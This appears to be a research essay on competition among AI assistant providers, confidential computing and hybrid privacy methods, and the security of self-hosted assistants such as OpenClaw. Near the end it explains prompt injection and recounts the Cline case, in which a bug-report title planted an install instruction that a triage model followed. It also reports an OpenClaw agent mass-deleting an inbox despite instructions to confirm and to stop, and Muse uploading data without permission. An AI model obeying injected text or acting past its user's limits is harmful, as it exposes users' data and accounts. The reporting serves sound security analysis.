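*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it, about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's. Multiplying users by minutes gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend on the three. App use accounts for much of the remaining gap. Similarweb counted an average of 9.5 billion website visits a month in the year to May, so most of September's 76 billion sessions must have been in apps, where ChatGPT is evidently much stronger than on the web.

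Session counts are a better measure of where people's data ends up, while user counts better indicate how many people already have an alternative available. All these figures are for chatbots and are of little use for judging assistants that run errands, since Muse and Dots appeared only in September.

### A fixed cost and a billion users

Four pressures favour large providers, and the cost of training is the most familiar. A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it, so its yearly cost per user is

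training cost ÷ number of users + cost of running the model for one user

Batching lowers the second part quickly and then stops helping. In Erdil's model of data-centre costs, efficient batches hold at most a few hundred users, which a modest company can reach. The first part keeps falling as long as new users arrive. If training a competitive model and keeping it up to date costs $1 billion a year, that is 91 cents per user with 1.1 billion users, about $4 with 245 million, and $1,000 for a startup with one million. At $20 a month, the startup would need about 4.2 million subscribers to cover that cost alone.

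Large providers can also use the revenue from their users to pay for more computing power. Epoch AI writes that revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, in an industry whose capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. It adds that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so other companies can still rent some, though this may change within a few years.

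Users may also bring an advantage in data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which more users produce more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. ChatGPT's record suggests the cycle is weaker than it sounds. ChatGPT had about 76% of chatbot website visits in June 2025, and presumably far more conversations to learn from than any rival, yet it lost 23 points of that share in a year.

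The main weakness in the argument from training costs is that a company can sell an assistant without training a model. It can download one, which almost eliminates the first part of the formula. High training costs limit how many companies make models, but not necessarily how many can sell assistants.

### The cost of leaving

Stored memory discourages users from switching assistants. An assistant that someone has used for a year has a record of which dentist they use, which airline they refuse to fly with and how they write to their landlord. With a new assistant, they have to build up that record again. People will switch only if the rival is better by more than the value of what they leave behind, and that value grows with use. A slightly better product may therefore attract only people who have never had an assistant.

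Wang's team found that combining a person's data from several services helped an AI agent predict their purchases, but that the agent was already useful with data from one. The team asked 15 people to download their own data from services including Amazon and Google. The agent then used a year of each person's history to try to pick out what they bought in the following three months from a list that also held 40 similar products. With only the Amazon history, it put at least one real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time. Adding Google searches and YouTube viewing raised this to 90.0%, a statistically significant gain. Shopping is only a small part of what an assistant has to know, though.

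The participants combined the data themselves, using an agent anyone can buy. A provider's ability to keep its users therefore depends partly on whether they can move their memory to another provider, which data portability laws aim to make possible.

People have so far left chatbots quite readily. Figures from the investment firm a16z (2025) show that 32% of ChatGPT's paying users and 43% of Gemini's were no longer paying after twelve months. In March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate. Huang reports that many of them appeared to move to Claude, whose US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Other people don't have to choose a single chatbot, since one in five AI users has more than one AI app, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026).

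This is good evidence against lock-in for chatbots, but weaker evidence against it for assistants, which also hold logins, spending limits and standing instructions that a user who switched would have to set up again. Using two assistants at once is also harder than using two chatbots, because assistants that manage the same calendar could accept different invitations for the same evening. Nobody has yet used Muse or Dots for a year, so it is too early to tell whether long-term users will find them hard to leave.

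### The button on the phone

Companies that own phones' operating systems or messaging apps can put their own assistant where people will meet it first. Most people carry one phone, and a rival must reach them through it. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper by the economist Scott Morton (2026) for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes what Google reserved for itself on Android as of July:

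- A long press of the home button opens Google's own tools, which can see what is on the screen.
- Only Google's spoken wake phrase runs on the low-power chip that listens all the time.
- Only one assistant at a time can search the data that a user's apps store on the phone.
- Only Gemini can use Android's built-in ways of carrying out tasks inside other apps.
- Only Google's services can use Gemini Nano, the model built into the phone.

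Scott Morton acknowledges that people can still install another assistant as an ordinary app, but such an app cannot do the things that make an assistant useful. The European Commission has since ordered Google to give rivals broader access in the EU by July 2027.

Web search suggests how much defaults are worth. Google paid Apple more than $20 billion a year, about 36% of the resulting search revenue, to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. It would probably not have paid that much if most people chose a search engine for themselves. In August 2024 a US court found that such deals had illegally protected Google's monopoly, because they kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve.

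In January 2026 Apple and Google also announced an agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. The built-in assistants on iPhones and Android phones will then both depend on Google's models. Scott Morton wants regulators to investigate, though she concedes that outsiders know too little about the contract to judge its effects.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Gemini's share of daily chatbot app users in the US rose from about 13% to 25% between August 2025 and February 2026. The likely reason, according to The Decoder, is Google's promotion of Gemini on Android, including through notifications. Meta AI similarly benefits from being built into apps that people already use. In Pew's survey, 14% of US adults had used it, more than twice as many as had used Claude.

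Copilot is the best counterexample. Microsoft builds it into Windows, and 17% of US adults say they use it at least sometimes, but it gets only about 2% of chatbot website traffic. That figure excludes people who use it inside Windows, but it suggests that a default can lead people to try a product without keeping them. ChatGPT has passed a billion users without being the main built-in assistant on iPhones or Android phones, although Apple lets Siri pass some questions to it. On American phones, where Android's defaults should help Gemini most, Similarweb found that Gemini's app grew more slowly than those of the other challengers.

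All of this applies better to chatbots than to assistants. A chatbot needs only a text box, which any app can offer, but an assistant that notices an incoming message, reads the screen and then opens another app needs the phone maker's permission at each step. Defaults are likely to matter more as people ask for help carrying out tasks rather than for answers to questions.

### Who can afford to lose money

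A company with enough money can give an assistant away until it has gathered users. At the hosted prices given earlier, a small model that writes 30,000 tokens a day costs about $11 a year to run. Providing it free to ten million people would cost about $110 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue but more than most startups could raise. The models behind Muse and Dots cost more, which puts startups at a greater disadvantage. Advertising adds to the cost of gathering users. OpenAI increased its US advertising spending more than ninefold in a year, and Anthropic more than twelvefold, according to Huang's figures for early 2026.

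Giving a product away makes business sense only if the company can earn the money back later, which it cannot do if customers can leave when the price goes up. Free products therefore concentrate the market mainly when combined with stored memory or control of the phone. Investors also cover challengers' losses. Claude's share of chatbot website visits rose from about 2% to nearly 9% in a year, which Anthropic could not have achieved without a great deal of outside money. But this funding creates competition between very rich companies and does little for a firm with ten employees.

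A long price war would also favour companies with income from other businesses. Meta can pay for Muse out of advertising revenue, and Scott Morton expects Google to cope with financial limits more easily than its newer rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors or subscribers to keep paying.

### Do open-weight models undo this?

Defenders of open-weight models reply that a company can sell the use of a model it didn't train. Alibaba trains Qwen, for example, but any host can run it. A host can compete on price, privacy or service without paying for training. Customers can also switch hosts more easily, because another host can offer the same model, which will use their stored memory in the same way if they can take it with them. Open-weight models therefore remove most of the first pressure and some of the second, but they don't change which assistant opens when someone presses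 a phone's home button.

The reply is right about hosting but explains less about where the models come from. A company that releases a model pays the full cost of training and gets no subscription from the people who download it, so it needs another reason to release it. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Alibaba sells cloud services. A release can also attract developers or hold down rivals' prices. Any of these reasons can disappear, as Meta showed when it kept Muse Spark closed after years of releasing Llama.

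People who have already downloaded a model keep it, but it will not improve much by itself. If developers stopped releasing new downloadable models, the existing ones would fall further behind closed models each year.

#### Washington and Beijing

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's calculation, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Anyone who refused to use Chinese models would give up about three months of progress, which is tolerable for most errands.

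American companies have mostly not refused to use Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of these models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs accept that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but they call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

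These are recommendations, and they would not stop a household from running Qwen on a laptop. They could still affect what households can get, because a company that does some federal work might drop Chinese models everywhere rather than maintain two versions of its product, and hosts of those models would then lose customers.

China may also restrict supply. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules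 and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Existing copies of Qwen and Kimi therefore seem safe, but the future of their successors is uncertain. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If licences were slow or hard to get, Chinese developers would have a reason to sell access to their best models from their own servers instead of releasing them. Customers outside China would then have more platform assistants to choose from and fewer models to download.

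Neither government has cut off anything yet, and American companies including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also release open-weight models. But a company that builds on these models depends on a few large firms finding it worthwhile to keep releasing them, and on two governments continuing to allow it. Public funding could add a supplier with other reasons to keep releasing models.

### A small company's private assistant

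Suppose a company of eight people sells a private assistant for $15 a month. The assistant runs Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba's open-weight model, on rented servers, and customers use it through an Android app. One customer left ChatGPT because she does not want a large company to have her data or her money.

At the assistant layer, the small company gets her subscription money and keeps her stored memory, so OpenAI, Google and Meta get neither. She does have to trust the eight people, who can read what she sends unless they have built the service to prevent it. The owner of the servers may be able to read it too.

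She still depends in part on the model's developer. Alibaba receives no data from her and cannot switch off the company's copy of the model, but the company relies on Alibaba for the next version. If none came, the company could move to Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It would then depend on one of the companies she wanted to avoid, although Google or OpenAI still would not see her data. Changing models also takes work, because the company would have to adapt its instructions and tool descriptions to the new model, as OpenJarvis's developers did for theirs.

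Whether she has escaped the large platforms at the cloud layer depends on who owns the servers. If the company rents them from Amazon, part of her $15 goes to Amazon. But Amazon has little power to raise the price or set terms, because the company can copy the same model to a smaller host's machines. That host would probably use Nvidia chips too, and neither she nor the company can do much about that. Some of her money therefore goes to Nvidia, although Nvidia never sees her mail.

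The user will notice the assistant's limits in her phone's operating system. The assistant can rebook her dentist appointment from a browser on its own server, because that does not involve her phone. But if a message from her sister is on the screen and she holds down the home button to ask the assistant for a reply, Google's tools will open instead.

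## Using cloud models without letting the provider read the data

Ordinary inference needs unencrypted text, so encrypting data on disks and across networks does not stop the host from reading it, as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). To protect the data, the provider can lock itself out of the computer while the model runs, or the user's device can send the provider less.

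### Promise, law and technical design

Meta promises Muse's users that their conversations stay out of its advertising systems. It also published Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) to help people judge how far to trust the assistant, but users can't see what happens on Meta's servers. Kerner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in late summer over what customer data their systems had accessed and kept. Outsiders have little evidence in such disputes beyond each side's account.

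A law adds penalties, and a regulator can demand records that users never see. Users can look up what the law requires and, in some places, request a copy of their data, but they can't tell whether a company is complying today. Enforcement is also slow. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 after making private information public without consent, and in 2019 the commission fined it a record $5 billion for further privacy violations (IT168, *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse*, 2026).

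Technical design can prevent a provider from reading users' data, whereas penalties apply only afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to run the model at home. In the cloud, the most developed method is confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The user's device can check that area before sending anything, but the user still has to trust whoever made the hardware and whoever examined the software.

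### How a phone checks a server

Suppose a phone sends a hospital letter to a cloud model for a summary. The letter goes to a protected area on the provider's server. In AMD's version, the processor encrypts the area's RAM so that only the virtual machine inside can use the contents, and the server's own operating system cannot decrypt them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Large models run mostly on AI chips, which need their own protection. Nvidia's recent chips have a confidential mode, and Google has added similar safeguards to TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

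Before sending the letter, the phone asks for remote attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware about which software the server is running. As the software starts, the hardware computes a digest of it, a short number that changes completely if even one character of the software is altered. The hardware signs the digest with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The phone then checks the signature, makes sure the statement isn't a replay of an old one, and compares the digest with the ones it accepts.

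The statement also certifies an encryption key whose private half exists only inside the protected area. The phone uses this key to encrypt the letter so that only the software in the protected area can decrypt it. The provider's staff and other servers can't read the letter as it crosses the provider's network.

A matching digest identifies the program but does not reveal what it does. Providers therefore record the digest of every version in a public log that they can add to but not edit, and some publish the programs as well. This makes it hard to target one person. If a provider built a special version to copy this user's letters, the phone would reject it unless its digest was in the log, where anyone could notice it.

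When the model finishes, the server sends back the encrypted summary and discards both texts. The user can't see the texts being discarded, so they have to rely on someone having read the attested program and confirmed that it keeps nothing.

None of this hides who sent the letter. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two measures for hiding the sender. Relays run by outside companies conceal the phone's network address. A separate server exchanges the phone's credentials for an anonymous token, which lets the server running the model confirm that the request comes from a legitimate device without identifying its owner.

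Confidential computing keeps people at the provider from reading the data, but the protected program can still use the data for the provider's benefit. For example, it could pick an advertisement based on the user's letter and tell the provider which one it chose. The published code would reveal this, which protects users better than a promise does, but only if someone reads the code and the press covers what they find.

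### Four private cloud services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in 2025, to summarise unread messages and help people write replies. The fourth service in the table comes from a much smaller company, sol pbc, which makes the journal software Solstone. The company prefers that customers run its small model at home, as jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026), but it sells access to the same model on protected servers for people whose computers are too old to run it.

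| | Apple | Google | Meta (WhatsApp) | Solstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | The programs themselves, and a test version of the server | Digests of the programs; auditors have read some source code | Digests of the programs; auditors have reviewed the design | The open-source app that checks the server |
| Public record | Software versions and, on Google Cloud, each piece of hardware | Software versions | Software versions | Accepted versions, built into each release of the app |
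| Hardware makers to trust | Apple; on Google Cloud, Nvidia, Intel and Google | AMD and Google | AMD and Nvidia | AMD and Nvidia, in Microsoft's data centres |

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It publishes every program its servers run, offers researchers a virtual copy of a server to attack, and limits the records that leave a server to fields approved in advance. In June 2026 it began running some of the service on Google's computers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will still trust only software Apple has approved, and that at least two independent hardware vendors must vouch for the software of any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. It said at the time that it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users of the expanded service had less protection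 than the design describes.

Users of Google's service at first had to take more on trust. In the 2025 design, the phone checked the first server it reached, which then communicated with the servers behind it, including the one that ran the model. Those servers checked one another against reference values held inside Google. An outsider could look up digests in the public ledger but could not inspect the attestation evidence for the whole chain. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google published an updated technical description, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit in September 2026. She adds that phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

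Solstone shows that a small firm can offer the same kind of check. Its app examines evidence from the AMD processor, the Nvidia chip and the record of what the machine loaded at startup, and it rejects processors whose built-in software is too old. The digests it accepts are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The company also published a list of unresolved gaps, which large providers seldom do.

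Businesses can buy similar protection. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere announced a confidential version of its Model Vault service, which it says prevents both Cohere and the cloud company that owns the computers from reading the data. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to open the software's source code so auditors can confirm that it doesn't store or leak prompts.

### Muse, Dots and memory

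The assistants that people use for errands do less than these services to keep data from the provider. According to IT168, a program called Sentinel runs alongside the assistant on each Muse user's cloud machine and keeps passwords and payment details from it. This limits the damage when Muse makes a mistake, but Meta operates the machine and can read what is on it.

Meta's Confidential VM is supposed to prevent Meta from reading user data, but it was still unavailable in early October. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Meta planned to release it later in 2026. The protections OpenAI has described for Dots do not prevent OpenAI from reading user data either. Fried calls Meta's new emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on the use of customer data, and that history is a good reason to wait for protections that a phone can verify.

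Assistants are also harder to protect than chatbots because they have to remember details such as a dentist's name from month to month and stay logged in to accounts such as a pharmacy's, whereas a server that summarises a letter can delete it immediately afterwards. Until September, Google's service erased everything when a task ended. Google now plans to add stored memory in encrypted databases, with the keys only on users' devices. When a model needs the memory, the phone will open an encrypted channel to the protected area, which will decrypt the data, use it, save anything new and encrypt it all again. Google has presented this as a technical capability, and its examples, such as resuming a conversation on another device, are not yet products.

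If the design works, it removes one of the main reasons for keeping an assistant's memory in the cloud in a form the provider can read. It may be less convenient for overnight tasks, because the keys are on a phone that could be switched off. Apple says its expanded service handles tasks in which the model uses tools, so protected servers can apparently do more than answer questions.

Keeping the provider from reading the data does not control what the assistant sends to other people. Chen writes that in tests before launch, Meta caught Muse uploading data without permission and opening a child's private iCloud photos. Muse could do the same things while running in a protected area, and Meta's staff might find them harder to notice.

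### Flaws in the software and the hardware

Attestation confirms that a server runs the published program, but that program can have bugs. A researcher at the security firm Sentry found one in the code that sets up Apple's servers when they start. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker who controlled a server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's activity logs to their own machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

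The case both supports Apple's approach and exposes a weakness in it. The researcher found the flaw using the virtual server that Apple provides, and could see in the published source code that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty. An outsider could not have done this with a closed system. But the flaw existed in a system that Apple had designed for scrutiny and promoted for two years, and fewer people would examine a less popular service.

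Professional audits are a partial substitute. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, reviewed the source code of the first server in Google's chain, as well as the relay that hides network addresses, the public log and the handling of crash reports. It found that, under certain conditions, timing differences at the relay could reveal who had sent a request. The leak would not expose the text of the request. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many users would obscure the pattern, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers Ernst & Young's examination of the controls Apple used to provision its servers over the year to April 2026. Such an examination is useful for testing whether a company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't involve trying to break in.

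Attacks on the hardware are more troubling because every service in the table depends on that hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The secrets included keys for signing attestation statements. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the phone's check. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

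That reply makes sense for a bank that rents servers and worries about hackers. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to keep data from the host, because the host has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing therefore still depends on the provider not tampering with its own machines. Apple makes forgery harder by keeping a ledger of its machines and requiring evidence from two vendors, so a key stolen from one processor is no longer enough. Google relies partly on the physical security of its data centres, which protects against intruders and rogue employees but not against Google itself deciding to tamper with the machines.

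Even so, the protection makes it harder for a provider to read its users' data. The company behind an ordinary assistant can search everyone's chats by changing its policy, but the provider of a protected one would have to secretly attack its own hardware or publish software that exposes the data. Few companies would take that risk to increase sales, though an intelligence agency interested in one person might. A court order would also have less effect on a service that doesn't store chats. The provider would have no old chats to hand over, and to start saving new ones it would have to release new software, which would be visible in the public log.

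### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, since the server never decrypts the data. A simple version works for addition. A user who wants a server to add 5 and 7 can secretly add 100 to the 5 and 200 to the 7, then send 105 and 207. The server returns 312 and the user subtracts 300 to get 12, so the server has done the addition without receiving either original number.

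A language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token and passes the results through more complicated functions, which requires much heavier mathematics than addition alone. In the usual schemes, each encrypted number also picks up a little random error at every step, and the server must repeatedly spend time removing it before it ruins the answer.

*Cachemir* (2026), a research paper on speeding up this process, reports less than 100 seconds per token on a graphics chip for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. At 100 seconds per token, a 100-word email would take almost four hours. The $2,000 home machine in the earlier cost comparison would write it in about two seconds with a larger model. An assistant that writes 30,000 tokens a day would need 35 days to complete one day's work. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the method impractical even for interactive searches. A hundredfold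 improvement would cut the time for the email to about two minutes, which might suit tasks that nobody is waiting for. But the models people want to use are many times larger than Llama-3-8B.

### Sending less

Most personal assistants send nearly every request to a cloud model, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. A hybrid assistant can withhold some of this data, and methods differ in what they withhold.

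Routing only the hard requests to the cloud saves energy and money, but it protects privacy haphazardly. A request for a limerick is handled locally, while a complicated question about a divorce settlement is sent out in full because the small model can't handle it.

Routing requests by sensitivity is a better fit for privacy. *IslandRun* (Malepati, 2025) proposes a system that gives each request a sensitivity score and each available computer a privacy score, and sends a request only to a computer whose privacy score is at least as high as the request's sensitivity score. In the paper's example, a doctor's question about treatment for a 45-year-old patient with diabetes scores 0.9. The doctor's laptop is busy and an office server scores only 0.8, so the request goes to a storage server at the doctor's home, which scores 1.0. A later question about common complications of diabetes scores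 0.3, and the system sends it to a public cloud model. If no suitable computer is free, the system returns an error instead of using one whose privacy score is too low.

The rule depends on accurate scores, but the owners of the computers set *P* themselves, and software has to estimate *s* from the text. The second question also shows how individually harmless requests can together reveal private information. A single question about diabetes reveals very little, but someone who asks about complications, then foot care, then life insurance has more or less told the provider the diagnosis.

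Personal details can be removed from sensitive text before it is sent to a cloud model. Malepati's system replaces names, ages and illnesses with labels such as "patient age", keeps a list of the originals on the user's side, and puts them back into the answer. This works well for a complaint to a landlord, which the model can write without the tenant's name or address, but badly when the answer depends on a removed detail, as when a user asks for a treatment and the illness has been replaced with a label.

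Software that looks for such details will also miss some. If it catches 99% of them and the assistant's outgoing text contains 40 a day, at least one will get through on about a third of days. A story can identify someone even without a name, because a village may have only one retired vet who is suing the parish council.

When the cloud is used to search rather than write text, the device can send a list of numbers representing a question's meaning instead of its words. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that this kept 99.9% of search quality, but they warn of risks because other researchers have reconstructed text from such numbers.

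#### MinionS

Long documents can stay on the user's computer if the cloud model only directs the work. In MinionS, a method that Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe in their account of two years of research, the cloud model splits a question into small tasks with simple instructions. A model on the user's computer carries out each task on a short section of the document, working on many sections in parallel. The cloud model then combines the results into an answer. Small models had failed at long documents because of the length of the text and the complexity of the instructions, so the researchers developed this method, which reduces both.

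On questions about financial reports, scientific papers and similar texts, MinionS achieved 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 5.7 times lower cost. A simpler version, in which the two models exchange messages and only the local one reads the document, reached 87.9% at 30.4 times lower cost. These results are dated, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model in 2024 and an ordinary laptop can now run better models than the ones MinionS used. The division of labour may still be useful, because home machines are slow at processing long texts and cloud models are still better at planning.

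MinionS was designed mainly to save money, and it protects privacy only partly. The cloud provider never receives the whole document, but it sees the question and whatever the local model extracts, which is by design the most relevant part. A later version, Secure Minions, runs the cloud model in a protected area on an Nvidia H100 chip, which the user's computer checks by remote attestation. The researchers report that even an administrator of the cloud machine cannot read the text. This requires a host willing to run its model this way, so a user can do it with an open-weight model on rented hardware but not with GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI offers it.

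The table compares what the provider could read if a user asked for help disputing a hospital bill, using a 60-page medical file.

| Method | What the provider can read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud model | The question, the file and the answer |
| Routing by difficulty | Nothing if the local model can cope, otherwise everything |
| Routing by sensitivity | Nothing, if the software recognises the file as sensitive |
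| Removing personal details | The medical history and the dispute, without most names and dates |
| MinionS | The question, the findings from the file and the answer |
| Secure Minions | No text, but the amount and timing of the traffic |
| Confidential computing | No text, but the amount and timing of the traffic |

The protections in the last two rows depend on the hardware and software working as intended. If they fail, Secure Minions exposes a few findings while plain confidential computing exposes the whole file, so combining the methods is worthwhile even though each adds complexity.

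### Who still gets paid

A provider that cannot read its users' data can still charge them, and the owner of the servers can still charge the provider. The clearest case is Apple, whose new models already depended on Google's technology and whose most demanding tasks now run on Google's computers too. Analysts attribute the move to both technical integration with Gemini-based features and the economics of scaling up AI infrastructure, according to Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable*. Google therefore earns income from iPhone owners even though they have strong protection against it reading their data.

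The chip market is no more open. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's newest system for confidential inference uses AMD processors instead of its own, probably because the system's audited software runs only on AMD's and Intel's type of chip. If Google can't easily do without AMD here, a small host can't either.

Encrypted memory could make it harder for users to switch to another assistant. When only Google's protected software can read the memory Google stores for a user, a rival assistant cannot use that memory unless Google provides a way to export it.

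Confidential computing does help small companies in one respect, because customers no longer have to rely on a reputation the company hasn't had time to earn. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's work with Apple will benefit all Google Cloud customers, and Solstone already rents protected machines from Microsoft. The eight-person company in the earlier example could do the same, and its customer would have much less reason to worry that its staff or the server owner were reading her mail. Part of her $15 a month would still go to Microsoft or Google, and the company would probably have fewer hosts to choose from, because it could only use those with the right chips.

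## Security and upkeep when users run their own assistant

People who run an assistant on their own hardware don't have to trust a provider with their data, but they also don't have its security staff. The fifth premise is that ordinary people cannot run the alternatives safely. The best test so far is OpenClaw, which spread to a great many home computers in 2026. Its record supports the premise for assistants with unrestricted access to someone's accounts. The premise is much weaker for an assistant that does a narrow job or is looked after by a competent person.

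### Control without security

Users have control when they decide what their assistant may do, and security when they can stop others, including strangers and the assistant itself, from going beyond that. iPhone owners have good security but limited control, because Apple decides what apps may do in the background. Many OpenClaw users have had broad control but poor security.

Users can lose control of an assistant even when it runs on their own hardware. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that Summer Yue, the Meta safety director, ran OpenClaw on her own Mac mini and told it to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting messages from her inbox anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Her instruction to confirm was a sentence in the model's input, and evidently no other part of the software enforced it.

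Choices about storage can also increase control without improving security. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source assistant that keeps what it learns in plain text files on the user's side instead of in an opaque database. The user and the assistant edit the same files, so corrections take effect at once, and users keep their notes if they switch software. This is a good argument for local storage as a form of ownership, but malware on the same computer could copy the files, as with Microsoft's Recall, so passwords need to be stored elsewhere. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, keeps the credentials it asks for out of the chat history and away from the model.

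### OpenClaw's first year

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and its earlier names were WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. It runs in the background on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and write files, run commands, control a browser and send messages, and it can start work without a prompt. Users add abilities by installing "skills" from a public store called ClawHub.

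Fort writes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that OpenClaw had 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when Steinberger joined OpenAI and the project became a foundation with OpenAI's support. By August 2026 it had more than 370,000. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users, and estimates of the number of users are rough. Zhu and colleagues write of "hundreds of thousands" in one place and "millions" in another.

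Many of these people ran OpenClaw on their own computers but used a cloud model, so whatever the assistant read still went to a large company. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, quote one user who was paying for Anthropic's Sonnet model to check 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled.

The security failures began with OpenClaw's control page, which only the user's own computer is supposed to reach. In early 2026, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly searched briefly and found hundreds of these pages open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read months of private messages and every key the assistant used, and could change what the owner saw. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 internet-facing installations, of which more than 15,000 (about 3%) were open to takeover through known flaws.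 Their owners could have lost everything the assistant had access to.

Keeping OpenClaw's control page off the internet did not stop attacks through malicious links and web pages. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29 that sent OpenClaw's access token to an attacker if the user clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then run any program on the user's computer. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), the security firm Oasis found that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the same computer while the user browsed normally.

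The same paper reports that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills, though many of these skills were probably careless rather than malicious. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes two that steal data from Macs. Users can't rely on a scanner to catch malicious skills, because scanners give different results. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three.

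Most of the weaknesses people reported would be familiar from older software. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues and counted 521 weaknesses. Failures to control access made up 35%, leaks of sensitive data 18% and injected or unchecked input 17%. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit each one.

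OpenClaw's security has improved since the spring. Its *Security* page says that on a normal installation only the user's own computer can reach the control page, and that strangers who message the assistant on most chat apps get a pairing code instead of an answer. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and the project fixed those it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as a partnership with OpenAI, so the best-known alternative to OpenAI's Dots gets some of its security from OpenAI.

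### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the text of any email or web page it opens as one stream of tokens. It has learned to infer from the wording and layout which parts are instructions to follow, but it can be wrong. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding text in a page, message or file so that the assistant treats it as its user's instructions.

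In January 2026, an attacker exploited an AI model that the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used to sort bug reports. The attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package. The model followed the instruction, which, together with several other flaws, let the attacker put the package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reports that thousands of computers ended up with OpenClaw installed without their owners' consent.

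An assistant is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." An assistant rebooking a dentist appointment has all three if it reads the user's calendar, opens the practice's website and sends an email.

Running the model at home does not prevent prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive in the email that the user wants the assistant to read, and a model on a laptop reads the same text as one in a data centre. A local model may also be easier to fool. For any assistant that can use tools, OpenClaw's security guide recommends modern models trained to resist such attacks, which probably steers many users back to the cloud.

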